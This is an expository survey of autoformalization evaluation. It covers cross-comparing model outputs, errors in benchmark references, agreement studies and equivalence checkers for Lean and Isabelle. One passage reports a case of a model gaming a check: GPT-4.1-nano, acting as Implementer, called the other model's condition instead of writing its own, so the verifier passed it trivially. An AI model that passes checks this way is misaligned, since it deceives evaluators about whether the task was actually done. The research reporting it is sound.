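# Evaluating formalizations by comparing model outputs with one another instead of with expert-written references

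## Formalizations and the problem with expert-written references

A formalization restates something from ordinary language, such as a theorem or a rule about who may join a clinical trial, in a language exact enough for a computer to check. People have written formalizations by hand for decades, mostly in mathematics, and the work is slow. Formalizing the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took 11 years, according to *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026). Language models now do this work in bulk, on anything from problem sets to whole textbooks, a practice researchers call autoformalization.

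Researchers usually check whether a model's output is right by comparing it with a reference, an expert-written version treated as the correct answer. But experts are scarce, and their references contain more mistakes than one might expect. Some researchers therefore compare the models' outputs with one another instead.

An example in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows most of what can go wrong. The source, the natural-language text that the model has to formalize, is a school-level problem: "Find the product of 0.6 recurring and 6. The answer is 4." The recurring decimal 0.666… is exactly 2/3, so the product is exactly 4. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to formalize the problem in the formal language Isabelle and printed four of its outputs. Each output introduces two real numbers, assumes a value for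 each and concludes that their product is 4.

| Output | Assumptions | Conclusion | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0.66, y = 6 | x × y = 4 | No |
| 2 | a = 2/3, b = 6 | a × b = 4 | Yes |
| 3 | x = 2/3, y = 6 | x × y = 4 | Yes |
| 4 | x = 0.6666, y = 6 | x × y = 4 | No |

Outputs 2 and 3 are faithful because their meaning matches the source exactly. Outputs 1 and 4 are false because they truncate the decimal. The correct products are 3.96 and 3.9996.

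### What a proof assistant checks

Isabelle and Lean are proof assistants, and most recent work uses Lean. A person or a model writes statements and proofs in the assistant's language, and the program runs two different checks on them.

Type-checking tests whether a statement is well formed. In Lean, this covers the syntax, whether each operation applies to the kind of object it receives, and whether the statement uses the library of existing definitions properly (Poiroux, Weiss et al., 2024, *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, retitled *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* in 2025). The check is fast and always gives the same result, which makes it a useful filter. Earlier autoformalization methods produced statements that passed between 4% and 57.2% of the time. But type-checking doesn't compare the statement with its source. All four outputs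 in the table are well formed, because 0.66 and 2/3 are both real numbers.

In the other check, a small core program, the kernel, verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. This gives mathematical certainty, but only about the statement as written. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) draws a "trust boundary" around the kernel because the kernel doesn't verify that the source is correct or that the formal statement translates it faithfully.

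Demanding a proof does expose some bad formalizations. Outputs 1 and 4 are false, so nobody will ever prove them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a less obvious example. It defines Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of 3 or more. This looks right and compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the claim can't be proved. A missing proof is hard to interpret, though, because a prover that isn't strong enough can also fail on a faithful statement.

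A wrong formalization can still be a true statement, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. Both "If x = 0.66 and y = 6, then x × y = 3.96" and "4 = 4" are easy to prove, but neither is faithful to the source. The second is what remains of the example if someone does the multiplication before formalizing it.

This has happened with open research problems. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Problem 124 from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion of the news on the Lean community's forum (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025), Buzzard first asked for somebody who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the Lean statement turned out to be weaker than the one Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

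A formalization can also prove the right main theorem but differ from the written proof in a lemma. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time with the Lean code published beside it. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. They object that the code cannot verify a lemma it doesn't contain. In other cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. Xena counts about 38 of these among the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, though OpenAI never said that the code stated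 those theorems.

### Scoring against a reference

Min and colleagues point out that no sound automatic method exists for comparing a formal statement directly with a natural-language one. Comparing two formal statements is easier. So for each problem in a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, an expert writes one formal reference, and a program compares each model output with that reference.

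The crudest programs compare text. Outputs 2 and 3 differ only in their variable names, but an exact-match test would treat them as different. Measures of text overlap do little better, and Poiroux and colleagues cite earlier work in which one of them, BLEU, correlated only weakly with accuracy. They built a logical test instead, BEq+, which runs proof scripts in Lean that try to derive the output from the reference and the reference from the output. BEq+ counts the output as correct if both derivations succeed. If the expert's reference for the example is identical to output 3, a program of this kind should pass output 2, after matching a with x and b with y, and fail outputs 1 and 4.

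Expert-written references have several advantages. Someone who understands the source has read it closely at least once. The reference can then be used to check any number of outputs, and a positive verdict comes with a proof that anyone can rerun. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) note in *SemantEq* that a trusted reference may already exist, since large formalization projects often write down their main statements before they start on the proofs. The obvious automatic substitute, back-translation, has a poor record. In this method, a language model turns the output back into natural language and a model compares the result with the source. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, re-examined outputs of the Herald translator and found that such a judge had rated about 97% of them correct, while human reviewers put the figure at 66%.

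The first weakness of expert-written references is that one source has many valid formalizations, which can differ by much more than variable names. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an exercise about "perfect sets". The original reference defined such a set explicitly, as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points. A later version uses the definition `Perfect`, which had since been added to Mathlib, Lean's main library. A mathematician would treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean somebody first has to prove that they agree, and a scoring program that can't find the proof will mark a correct output wrong. As Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues say of their own method, a rejection means only that the search for a proof failed.

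Writing the reference can also be as hard as the task it is meant to score. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) makes this point about mathematics and logic in general, and the recurring decimal problem is a small example. Its source includes the sentence "The answer is 4". Without that sentence, "Find the product" asserts nothing, so there is no theorem to formalize until somebody works out the answer. That takes a few seconds here, but much longer for problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates. The paper introducing the benchmark PutnamBench estimates that roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer in this way.

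At research level, the obstacle is usually the definitions. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Another AI-written project states and proves the classification of finite simple groups. The file containing that statement depends on over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that fix the statement's meaning. Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions. An expert writing an independent reference would have to redo much of that work.

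One complaint is that comparison with a reference generally yields only pass or fail, so an output that drops a hypothesis scores the same as nonsense. Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Gold Standards*, add that the equivalence test can only run on outputs that type-check, so an output with the right content but a small syntax error gets no credit. They also list a more basic assumption, that the reference is correct.

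### How often references are wrong

ProofNet is a set of 371 exercises from undergraduate mathematics, and much of the research on autoformalization reports scores on it. Poiroux and colleagues found formalization mistakes in 118 (31.8%) of its published Lean 4 entries and released a corrected set called ProofNet#. In one of the faulty ProofNet entries that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the exercise is to prove that the greatest lower bound of a set A equals minus the least upper bound of −A, the set of negatives of A's members. The Lean reference omits the minus sign before the least upper bound.

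Min and colleagues count at least 58 errors that people have found and fixed among PutnamBench's 672 Lean statements since publication, or 8.6%. This rate is lower than ProofNet's, but it is a minimum because it includes only errors that users happened to notice, whereas ProofNet's comes from a review of the whole set. Announcing the benchmark on the Lean forum, Tsoukalas (2024) said that the team had cross-checked its formalizations but that the benchmark was probably still imperfect. Some errors become apparent only when somebody tries to prove the statement. According to *Aleph prover*, a page by Logical Intelligence, the company's Aleph system fixed faulty formalizations of 15 PutnamBench problems while working on their proofs in late 2025. The count of 58 may include some of these.

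The same pattern appears in miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes years in which successive papers each reported and fixed a few of its errors. Ospanov and colleagues then checked the whole set. They found that the formal and informal statements differed for more than half of the problems, corrected over 300 Lean statements, and identified 16 problems that were unprovable as stated. Many of the other discrepancies were simplifications. One Isabelle reference that Zhang and colleagues quote is for a problem asking for the minimum value of an expression, which is 12. The reference includes only the claim that the expression is never less than 12 and omits the claim that it can equal 12.

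A bad reference can make wrong outputs pass and faithful ones fail. Suppose the expert in the running example had written 0.66. Output 1 would then match perfectly and pass, while outputs 2 and 3, the faithful ones, would fail. On a benchmark like the uncorrected ProofNet, a flawless formalizer scored by strict comparison would fail on all 118 faulty entries and could score no higher than 253 out of 371, or 68%. A worse formalizer that tended to make the same mistakes as the experts could score higher.

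That tendency is plausible. Both people and models can easily cut a decimal short, and a model may also have seen the references in its training data. On the Lean forum, Rute and Poiroux (2024) discussed ways to prevent such exposure, but Rute feared that it was already too late for ProofNet.

Errors in the reference statements also distort theorem provers' scores, because benchmarks use the same statements as targets for proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two provers on 20 problems whose statements were provably defective, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores because they are easier to prove than the originals, and scores fell when the repaired ProofNet# replaced ProofNet. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible total score is not evidence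 that the individual statements are sound.

More proofreading would help, and the corrected benchmarks are clearly better than the old ones, but proofreaders also revise their verdicts. Poiroux and colleagues published a collection of outputs that people had labelled correct or incorrect. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues used 1,303 pairs from it, 471 of them labelled "equivalent". After they adjudicated the labels again, the number of pairs labelled "equivalent" fell to 369.

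### Comparing outputs with one another

Logical equivalence is symmetric, so a test for it does not require either statement to be the standard. Reference-based scoring adds the assumption that the reference is correct and that any difference is an error in the other statement. Without that assumption, the same program can compare two model outputs that nobody has verified.

Li, Wu and colleagues state the underlying principle that correct formalizations are logically equivalent, whatever symbols they use. So two outputs with different meanings cannot both be faithful, at least when the source has a single clear meaning. Of the six pairs among the example's four outputs, only outputs 2 and 3 are equivalent. The other five pairs differ in the values they assume, since 0.66, 0.6666 and 2/3 are three different numbers. The outputs therefore fall into three groups, and comparing them shows, without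 an expert-written reference, that at most one group can be right.

Comparing model outputs also works outside mathematics. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) did this without an answer key, giving pairs of models 96 documents with the entry criteria of clinical trials. In each pair, one model turned the numerical criteria into a logical condition in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The other read the same text, without seeing the thresholds that the first had extracted, and wrote a program that decides who is eligible. The verifier then checked whether the program always gave the same answer as the condition. When the answers differed, Maji compared the extracted thresholds to tell a direct contradiction from a criterion that one model had missed.

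Without a good reference, comparing outputs with one another can miss an error that they all share. If GPT-4 had written 0.66 in all four outputs, they would have agreed perfectly and all been wrong. This is the most serious problem with the approach. Agreement is evidence about correctness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the outputs were produced.

Two outputs can also be compared by asking whether they say the same thing. The order of the outputs doesn't affect the answer, but the amount of calculation allowed in the comparison does. Li, Wu and colleagues report that their own logical test would count "4 = 4" as equivalent to the correct formalization, though hardly any reader would.

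A judge, usually a human or a language model, answers "Which is better?" with a preference. The order of the outputs matters here, since swapping them reverses the answer. Zhang and colleagues put this question to two people, who ranked three formalizations of each of 100 mathematical statements and did not always agree. The expert-written reference was one of the three candidates and had no special standing. The rankers could declare ties, since correct formalizations can take various forms.

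The recurring decimal shows the difference between asking whether two outputs mean the same thing and asking which is better. Outputs 1 and 4 differ in meaning, and a comparison for sameness establishes only that. A judge asked for a preference could sensibly choose output 4, because its product misses 4 by 0.0004 while output 1's misses it by 0.04, but output 4 is still false. Outputs 2 and 3 have the same meaning and are both correct, so a judge who has to pick one can only go by something like the choice of letters. Style does affect such judgements. Zhang and colleagues count conciseness as part of a formalization's quality, and they fault one miniF2F reference for needless variables and hypotheses while accepting that its meaning is correct. A preference for one formalization over another therefore doesn't establish that the preferred one is faithful or that the other is unfaithful.

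## Producing the outputs to be compared

Agreement between two outputs is evidence about the source only if it results from reading the source. A model run twice on the same input without randomness will produce the same output, whether or not it is correct, and two models given the same notes will tend to repeat them. Researchers therefore need outputs that could have differed. They can rerun one model with randomness, reword the source, change the prompt or switch to another model. These methods expose different errors.

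### Rerunning one model

A language model picks each piece of text from a range of likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. In some set-ups chance plays no part, so comparing reruns of the same request would be pointless. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Surface Sensitivity in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, sent each of four GPT models 50 pairs of identical requests, and both requests in each pair returned identical text.

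Li, Wu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and drew ten outputs per problem. With GPT-4, at least one of the ten was correct 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points more often than a single output was. Drawing more than ten added little. Poiroux and colleagues drew 50 outputs at a low temperature, because the failures they had inspected often needed only a small fix to type-check. They discarded the outputs that failed the type check and chose one of the rest using a measure of text overlap, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ProofNet from 31.0% to 45.0%. *FMC* (2025) reports a similar benefit from resampling outputs for competition problems and attributes it to the randomness of model outputs.

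Rerunning a model can expose errors that it makes only some of the time. GPT-4 sometimes wrote 0.66 and sometimes 2/3 for the recurring decimal, so a second output could reveal the error. If a model misreads a source the same way every time, comparing its reruns won't reveal the mistake.

Reruns can also reveal that the source has more than one reading. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalize 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, five times each at temperature 1.0. One requirement gives a threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next gives another for "200 to 400 mL/min". The model's outputs disagreed about a flow of exactly 200. In all, 12 of the 64 requirements produced outputs with different meanings. Hall and Eiers report an average of 1.59 distinct versions per requirement, which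 works out at about four versions among the five outputs for each of the 12. (They also report that 44.0% of pairs agreed. That can't be the rate within requirements, since the 52 unanimous requirements alone account for 81% of those pairs.)

The model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all five outputs agreed on each. This made the text more precise, but the model supplied the interpretation, so the agreement doesn't show that the engineers who wrote the requirements intended that interpretation. Hall and Eiers therefore return the rewritten text to the user for review.

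Asking for several outputs in one reply is cheaper than making separate requests, but the model can then see its earlier outputs as it writes each new one. Moore and Shah (2026), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, asked for ten "unique" formal statements at once, at temperature zero. Asking for unique outputs may also make them differ more. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, formalized 64 rules for configuring cloud services and found some disagreement among the outputs for 20 of them (31%). In a larger study, they used a single prompt that asked for ten distinct formalizations, and the outputs disagreed for 152 of 176 statements (86%). The larger study also included deliberately altered rules and left out background information, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

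### Changing the wording, the prompt or the model

Rewording the source text tests whether a model's interpretation depends on the particular wording. The paraphrase has to preserve the meaning, because otherwise the outputs should differ. Moore and Shah had two models write paraphrases from the benchmark's formal statements instead of the original text. This requires a reference, and the paraphrases inherit its mistakes and any assumptions it spells out. Using such paraphrases may also make the task easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first Lean output type-checked 47.2% of the time with its own paraphrases and 37.5% of the time with the original wording, perhaps because the paraphrases were already phrased more like Lean.

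Changing the prompt can change how a model interprets an unclear passage. With one prompt, the model might have to read the passage literally, while with another it can infer what the writer intended. If the outputs then disagree, either the source is unclear or the two prompts contained different instructions.

Using a second model guards against tendencies peculiar to the first. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a commercial service from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, that uses multiple models to translate text into logic. If the service detects more than one valid interpretation, it can return the competing interpretations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding*.

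Software engineers have long used a similar method called N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the results are compared. The method depends on the versions failing independently, and using different models doesn't guarantee that. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, collected 48 implementations of one specification from a mix of agents, models and programming languages, and many of them still failed together. To find out which kind of variety helps, researchers have to separate the effects of each. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a study designed to do this, with twelve models, five programming languages and three prompting strategies on 224 problems.

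The second formalization can come from a rule-based program instead of a language model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a program that uses fixed rules to derive logical formulas from a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and a solver that checks the language model's output against those formulas. The analysis can keep more than one reading of an ambiguous sentence, such as "Every nurse checks a pump", which could mean one pump for everybody or a different pump for each nurse. A rule-based program will also make mistakes, but there is no particular reason to expect the same mistakes as the language model's.

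### How shared information creates agreement

Two outputs are separately derived if neither model saw the other's work or a common interpretation of the source. Otherwise, both can contain the same mistake. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how mistakes carry over in this way in software. They gave three models the written requirement for a programming-contest problem and a program that failed to meet it, without mentioning the fault. Each model wrote a formal specification, and a verifier checked the program against it.

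A faithful specification should fail on a faulty program, but 185 specifications passed across 903 faulty programs and three models. Wang and colleagues used test runs to classify these: 111 had followed the program's wrong behaviour, and 74 were too weak to expose it. They also had the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone before seeing the code. This raised the number of correct specifications only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Evidently, a model can form its own reading of the requirement and still abandon it after seeing someone else's.

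When the code was hidden altogether, only 9.3% of the specifications written for correct programs passed the verifier, compared with 18.5% when the code was shown. Verification depends on details about loops and memory that the requirement doesn't contain.

Separate outputs usually have to share a vocabulary as well. A solver treats `temp` in one output and `dialysate_temperature` in another as different variables even when they mean the same thing, so researchers often fix the variables beforehand. Hall and Eiers put the same list of 85 variables into every prompt. In *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, AWS calls the variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. Whoever writes the list therefore does part of the formalizing, and every model uses that part.

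Anything missing from the list is missing from all the outputs. In another experiment, Hall and Eiers planted a defect in each of the 64 hemodialysis requirements, and the formal version changed for 63 of them. It did not change for the remaining one because the variables could not express the difference. The formal language can have the same effect. Theirs describes the machine's current state and cannot express time, so a requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped" becomes a condition on the present moment. If all the outputs lose "remains stopped", they will still agree with one another.

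Outputs can also share errors that come from the background information given to the model. Acar and Goldweber had a language model write a briefing on the background to each rule and gave it to the model that produced the formalizations, so a mistake in the briefing could affect every output. They also used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write the formalizations and to help choose among them, and they acknowledge that it could misinterpret a statement in the same way in both roles.

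### Maji's experiment with two readers

Maji tested how much models agree when they read the source text separately. In the first version of the experiment, however, the model that wrote the eligibility condition (the Specifier) and the model that wrote the program (the Implementer) received the same ready-made list of facts from each clinical-trial document. Dafny's verifier accepted 50 of 52 programs on the first attempt, and the specifications also passed a check that used planted errors. These results did not show that the models understood the trials in the same way, because the text had already been interpreted for them in the list.

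In the main experiment, the Specifier and the Implementer independently read the raw text of 96 documents. Both had to use an approved list of variable names and record each numerical criterion as a variable, a comparison and a number, such as age ≥ 18. The Implementer needed the names and types of the variables in the Specifier's condition to write a compatible program, so it saw those but not the numbers or comparisons. It wrote its program from its own list of criteria and had one attempt to pass the verifier.

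When the proof failed, the document counted as a contradiction if the models had recorded incompatible limits for the same variable, and as a coverage gap if one model had merely missed something. Maji excluded documents for which a model produced unusable output, so the totals vary.

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Contradiction | Coverage gap | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 91 |
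| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% | 91 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% | 96 |

Even when one model filled both roles, about two in five documents had disagreements. Some were small, such as age > 18 versus age ≥ 18. Others were complete reversals, such as age ≥ 18 versus age < 18 in one document. Without a reference, Maji could not determine which model was right, if either was.

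In the same-model test, the two readings agreed less often when the list of criteria was longer: on 78.6% of documents with one to three recorded limits, 52.8% of those with four to seven, and 15.4% of those with eight or more. Much of this fall is expected, because a single mismatch makes the whole document count as a disagreement. If the readings had an independent 88% chance of matching on each limit, they would match on 77% of documents with two limits, 53% with five, and 28% with ten. The observed 15.4% is even lower, but it comes from only 13 documents. An agreement rate for whole documents therefore depends heavily on how many limits each document contains.

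The result fell from 53.0% to 14.3% when GPT-4.1-mini and the weaker GPT-4.1-nano swapped roles, making GPT-4.1-nano the Implementer. Maji acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the models' roles from the effect of changing their prompts, because the two changed together. The Specifier's prompt always demanded a literal reading, while the Implementer's allowed it to infer limits from clinical intent.

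The design also treats the two models' omissions differently, which may have contributed. The Implementer's program could use only the variables that the Specifier had found, so if the Specifier missed a criterion, the program could not include it and the proof could still succeed. A weak Specifier could therefore make agreement easier. If the Implementer missed a criterion that the Specifier had found, the proof would normally fail. GPT-4.1-nano, as Implementer, found on average only 44.2% of the variables that GPT-4.1-mini had found as Specifier. GPT-4.1-mini found 76.4% when the roles were reversed.

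The difference in prompts also affects the same-model result. Maji treats 59.3% as the baseline for separate readings without a gap in ability, but the two readings followed different instructions. A criterion that mentions only "adult patients" could produce age ≥ 18 under the interpretive prompt and nothing under the literal one. Running the same prompt twice might have produced more agreement. Maji did not test this, but the prompts may also help explain why the newest pair agreed less often than GPT-4.1-mini did with itself, since models that follow instructions more closely could disagree more when the instructions differ.

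The list of variables also leaked some information. In one same-model case, the Implementer's program included a line for eGFR, a measure of kidney function, with a comment that the Implementer had no information about any limit. The eGFR criterion came from the variable names, which reflected what the Specifier had found. The same program required the patient's age to be no greater than a variable called `max_life_expectancy_years`, a rule with no basis in the Implementer's own reading.

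In another case, GPT-4.1-nano did not produce its own condition. It wrote in a comment that its reading contained no numerical limits on age or body-mass index, and its program then called the Specifier's condition and returned the answer. The verifier accepted this because the condition is equivalent to itself. Maji's separate search for such calls found this case and no others, but it checked only for direct calls by name. Removing the case lowered that pair's agreement from 14.3% to 13.2%.

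Maji ran the experiment three times. The average agreement rates stayed close to those in the table, at 58.8%, 53.9%, 12.4% and 34.3%. Outcomes for individual documents were much less stable. Only 71.9% of documents kept the same outcome in all three runs of the same-model test, and only 51.0% did with the newest pair. A single run can therefore give a fair estimate of the agreement rate over many documents, but it is weak evidence about any one document.

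### One model with a reworded source

Feng and colleagues found far more agreement, at least among outputs that type-checked. They took theorems from ProofNet# and miniF2F and reworded them with 60 fixed rules that leave formulas unchanged. One rule replaces "if … then" with "whenever", and another replaces "abelian group" with "commutative group". Four GPT models formalized the original and reworded versions, giving 3,899 pairs of outputs. Both outputs type-checked in 602 pairs, and BEq+ judged all 602 equivalent.

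Feng and colleagues conclude that rewording mainly affects whether an output compiles and has little effect on the meaning of outputs that do compile. For example, the model o1 correctly used the Mathlib name `IsSimpleGroup` when the source contained "if", but used the nonexistent `SimpleGroup` when it contained "implies". The finding about meaning covers only the 15% of pairs in which both outputs compiled, and these probably came from the easier theorems.

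Accuracy was also very low, with 4.9% to 11.0% of the outputs from the original wording judged correct against the references, in samples of about 100. Feng and colleagues gave two reasons to reject the possibility that pairs of wrong outputs were agreeing by coincidence. First, the share of cases where only the original wording produced a correct output was within one percentage point of the share where only the new wording did, and they expected coincidence to make these shares unequal. Second, when both outputs were wrong, it was usually because neither compiled, so those pairs contained no well-formed statements that could share an error.

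The first reason is weak. When two outputs share an error, both are wrong, so the pair belongs to neither of the groups being compared. The equal numbers in those groups show only that rewording fixed outputs about as often as it broke them. The second reason is more relevant and explains much of the low accuracy, since no more than about a quarter of the outputs compiled. But "usually" allows for the possibility that some compiled pairs share an error.

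The published figures don't show how many shared errors there were. For all eight combinations of model and dataset, the percentage of pairs listed as "both correct" equals the percentage in which both outputs compiled. Taken literally, this would mean that every compiled pair was correct. On miniF2F, those percentages run from 14.6% to 20.6%, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of at most 11.0%. The table may count compiled outputs as correct, in which case it provides no evidence about shared errors.

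A model given nearly the same text twice can make the same error both times, so matching errors may not be coincidental. Feng and colleagues compared the structure of 15 pairs of compiled outputs from the model o3 and found a median similarity of 1.000, the maximum, so the model was mostly writing the same statement again. Such agreement shows that the model's interpretation doesn't depend on a particular phrase, but not that the interpretation is faithful to the original text.

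Disagreement within one model can be more informative, as one of the paper's examples shows. The source problem is to prove that the integers modulo n, for n greater than 1, are not a group under multiplication. The model o3 formalized the original wording as the claim that no group structure exists on the integers modulo n, which matched the reference. It formalized the new wording as the claim that some element a has no b with ab = 1. Feng and colleagues count the second output as incorrect because it is weaker than the first. But the first is false, because Lean's `Group` allows any operation and the integers modulo n form a group under addition. The second is true, since a = 0 has no inverse, and a missing inverse is what stops multiplication from forming a group here. Scoring against the reference marked the wrong output as correct, whereas comparing the two outputs would have shown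 that at least one of them needed checking. Both also appear to be well formed, in which case they should have been an exception to the perfect agreement among compiled pairs.

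## Testing whether two formalizations say the same thing

Once a model has produced several outputs, a program called an equivalence checker has to decide which of them have the same meaning. Checkers differ mainly in how much reasoning they allow between one statement and the other. Plain text comparison allows none, so it separates statements that any mathematician would treat as identical. A checker that allows any valid proof equates even unrelated statements. Recent work mostly looks for a rule between these two extremes.

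### Matching text and unfolding definitions

The strictest test, an exact text match, counts outputs 2 and 3 of the recurring decimal example as different only because their variable names differ. Measures of text overlap such as BLEU still give high scores when the differences are small, but a small difference can change the meaning. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which `CommGroup` replaces `Group`. Nearly all of the text stays the same, but the new version covers only groups with commutative multiplication.

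Lean has a built-in notion of sameness called definitional equality. Two expressions are definitionally equal if Lean can turn them into the same expression by computing and unfolding definitions. Variable names don't matter, so Lean versions of outputs 2 and 3 would pass. But the result depends on how the library defines things. For a natural number n, n + 0 is definitionally equal to n but 0 + n is not, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the test separates x + y = z from y + x = z but identifies 1 + 1 = 2 with 2 = 2, even though only the first of these contains addition.

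*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) evaluated several tests on 200 pairs, each a model output and a ProofNet reference. Experts judged 70 of the pairs equivalent. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that the experts judged equivalent, and recall is the share of the 70 equivalent pairs that the test accepted.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
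|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | none accepted | 0% | 65.0% |
| BLEU, best threshold | 63.0% | 24.3% | 68.5% |
| Definitional equality | 100% | 11.4% | 69.0% |
| Language-model judge, majority of 16 votes | 70.6% | 85.7% | 82.5% |
| BEq | 100% | 72.9% | 90.5% |

Accuracy makes the strict tests look better than they are, since a program that rejected every pair would score 65%. Definitional equality never accepted a non-equivalent pair, but it accepted only 8 of the 70 equivalent ones. BEq, Liu and colleagues' own test, uses short proofs.

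### Why provable equivalence is too loose

Checking whether a prover can derive each statement from the other is an obvious alternative, but it would treat any two provable statements as equivalent. In standard logic, if Q has a proof, then every P implies Q, and the derivation can ignore P. Yu and colleagues give the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, which both now have Lean proofs. Any two refutable statements also imply each other, because a false statement implies everything.

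In the recurring decimal example, outputs 2 and 3 come out equivalent, as they should. Outputs 1 and 4 also come out equivalent, because both are false, even though they give x different values. Outputs 2 and 3 are also equivalent to "4 = 4" and to Fermat's Last Theorem. With a strong enough prover, this test only separates true outputs from false ones.

An output with contradictory hypotheses also passes the test. For example, an output that assumes both x = 0.66 and x = 2/3 is true whatever its conclusion, because no number satisfies both. On a benchmark of known theorems, the faithful formalization is true too, so the test groups every true output with the correct ones, including trivial and vacuous outputs.

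Open problems are a partial exception until somebody solves them. If nobody can prove or refute the faithful formalization, the prover can't show that another output is equivalent to it by proving both or refuting both. It has to derive each statement from the other, which it couldn't do if the output were so weak that it was trivial.

### Comparing premises and conclusions separately

Li, Wu and colleagues divide each statement into its premises and its conclusion. Two outputs count as equivalent if their premises are equivalent and their conclusions are too. Outputs 1 and 4 now fail, because x = 0.66 and x = 0.6666 are different premises. To detect contradictory premises, the method replaces the conclusion with a false one, such as 0 = 1, and tries to prove the new statement. If the proof succeeds, the premises contradict each other.

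The program also has to work out which variable in one output corresponds to which in the other. Five variables can be paired in 120 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, so trying every pairing soon becomes impractical. When the conclusion is an equation or an inequality, Li, Wu and colleagues avoid the pairing by introducing a new variable, α, for the difference between its two sides. Output 3 becomes "if x = 2/3, y = 6 and α = xy − 4, then α = 0", and output 2 becomes the same statement with a and b in place of x and y. The program then compares only what the premises imply about α. Outputs 2 and 3 both give α = 0, while output 1 gives −0.04 and output 4 gives −0.0004.

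The method counts "4 = 4" as equivalent to the correct outputs because the difference between its two sides is also 0, and only α is left to compare. By the same calculation, "if x = 1/2 and y = 8, then xy = 4" should also pass, although it belongs to a different problem. Li, Wu and colleagues call the "4 = 4" case unintended reasoning and use back-translation as a second check to catch it.

For other conclusions, such as "n is even", the program pairs variables by the similarity of their names and tries only the best few pairings. In the paper's example, the source statement is that 4 raised to the sum of five positive integers is divisible by 2. The integers are named a, b, c, d and e in one output and x, y, z, u and v in the other. The program pairs them up and correctly finds the outputs equivalent, but both are wrong because they allow all five integers to be zero, and 4⁰ = 1 is not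 divisible by 2.

Splitting the statements doesn't remove all trivial equivalences. "If x > 0, then x + 0 = x" and "if x > 0, then x × 1 = x" have the same premise, and both conclusions are provable without it, so the statements count as equivalent. The split can also separate statements that a reader might equate, because the conclusions no longer match if one output merely repeats a premise in its conclusion.

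### Restricting the proof

BEq compares whole statements but limits the proofs that may connect them. Liu and colleagues reason that people can usually see an equivalence quickly, so a brief proof should be enough to show it. To test whether statement A follows from statement B, the program enters B into Lean as a theorem with its proof left blank and then tries to prove A. It first runs `exact?`, which searches the library and the available hypotheses for a fact that finishes the proof. If this fails, a language model writes short proofs using only eleven of Lean's proof commands, called tactics. These can apply a known result, split a statement into parts or rewrite it, but they include no arithmetic solver. A proof counts only if it uses B. The program then swaps A and B and repeats the test, and it treats the statements as equivalent only if both directions succeed.

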